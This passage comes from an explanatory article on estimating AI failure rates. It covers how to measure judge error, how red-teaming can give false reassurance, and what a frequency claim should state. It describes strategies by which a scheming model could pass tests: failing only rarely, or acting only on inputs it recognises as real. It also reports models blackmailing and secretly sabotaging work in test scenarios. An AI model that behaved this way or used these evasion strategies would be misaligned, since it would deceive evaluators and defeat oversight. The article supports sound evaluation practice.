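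Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors with the same prompt and settings they use for the count, including the limit on response length. Opus 4.8's measured error rate was only 50.0 per cent until the team raised this limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, because the lower limit had cut off some responses before they reached the label.

### Models that fail only on a rare cue or when unobserved

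A perfect judge and a truly random sample can still give false reassurance about a model that hides its behaviour. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two simple strategies a scheming model could use to pass.

One strategy is to misbehave very rarely. Redwood assumes that a developer could test a model on perhaps 0.1 per cent as many inputs as it will receive in deployment. Suppose the test has a million inputs and deployment has a billion, and the model attempts something catastrophic on one input in 100 million, chosen arbitrarily. The test has a 1 per cent chance of catching an attempt, while the model will make ten attempts in deployment on average. A clean test correctly shows that r is below about 3 in a million, but that rate is far too high for a catastrophe. The strategy fails if the model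 will have only a few chances to do serious damage, because passing up most of them would leave it little chance of doing any.

The other strategy is to act only on inputs that testers couldn't have made. An agent at an AI company might wait for a context of a million tokens that includes its own experiments and research papers published after its release. Then even the limit on r is wrong. Suppose a model fails in one of every 1,000 uses that it takes to be real, always recognises real use, and recognises 99 per cent of tests as tests. The measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the true rate.

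Some published results seem to have been affected by models recognising that they were being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0 to about 7 per cent. Changing a model's internals can affect its behaviour in other ways, so recognising the test may not have been the only reason for the original rate of 0. Suspecting a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

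In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. This is evidence against careless or frequent sabotage, but a model following either of the strategies described above would probably have passed.

In an example from Redwood Research, a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is scheming, and wants a test that stops 95 per cent of scheming models and passes 90 per cent of the others. A model that is not scheming would then be 18 times as likely to pass as one that is, so a pass would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1.4 per cent. Redwood thinks that red-teaming might achieve a ratio of 2 but would struggle to reach 10. For the model that acts once in 100 million inputs, a test that finds no failures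 in a million inputs gives a ratio of only 1.01.

Searching harder doesn't solve the problem, because a strong enough search will probably make even a safe model misbehave. CSET suggests testing a version of the model without its safeguards alongside the protected one, which offers a partial check on a search that finds nothing. If the team can't make the unprotected version fail either, it has learned little from failing to break the protected one.

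Redwood's argument applies only to a model that has a reason to hide a failure and can do so reliably. When a chatbot makes up a fact because it doesn't know the answer, the failure probably doesn't depend on who is watching, so a random sample is still good evidence of how often it happens. For deliberate sabotage, a low rate shows only how the model behaved on those inputs under those conditions. Redwood still considers red-teaming worthwhile, because it could catch a careless schemer, but would put more effort into safeguards that work even if the model is scheming.

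### What a claim should state

A claim about frequency should give enough information for someone else to repeat the measurement and to know when it no longer applies. Here is an invented example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant tells a user that it has run a test when it hasn't |
| Distribution | Responses to messages drawn at random from September's chats with the previous model, excluding API traffic and chats with attached files |
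| Permitted search | None for the estimate; the testers fixed the model version, system prompt, definition and judge before the count |
| Attempts made | One response to each of 1,000,000 messages, in a single run. Earlier, a red team tried about 300 versions of 12 scenarios to develop the definition, and the count includes none of them. The testers also measured 19 other kinds of failure and published all the results |
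| Estimate | 5 in 100,000 responses, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 6.9 |
| Judge error | The judge flagged 140 responses, of which two reviewers confirmed 40. It caught 160 of 200 failures that people had found without it |
| Conditions that void the claim | A change to the model, system prompt or tools; a new group of users; users who deliberately try to cause the failure; evidence that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test |

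Dividing the 40 confirmed failures by the judge's 80 per cent catch rate gives an estimate of 50 per million. The interval allows for chance variation in the count and the catch rate, but not for differences between September's messages and later ones, or for the possibility that missed failures are harder to spot than the 200 known ones.

If the evidence were instead a failure that a red team had found among 10,000 of a simulator's seeds, the estimate would be only a lower limit, one in 200,000. Anyone reporting it would have to name the simulator and state how many other simulators the team had tried.

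For a service that produces 10 million responses a day, the example predicts between 360 and 690 failures a day. The developer can check this in the first week after release by running the same judge and human review on a random sample of real responses.
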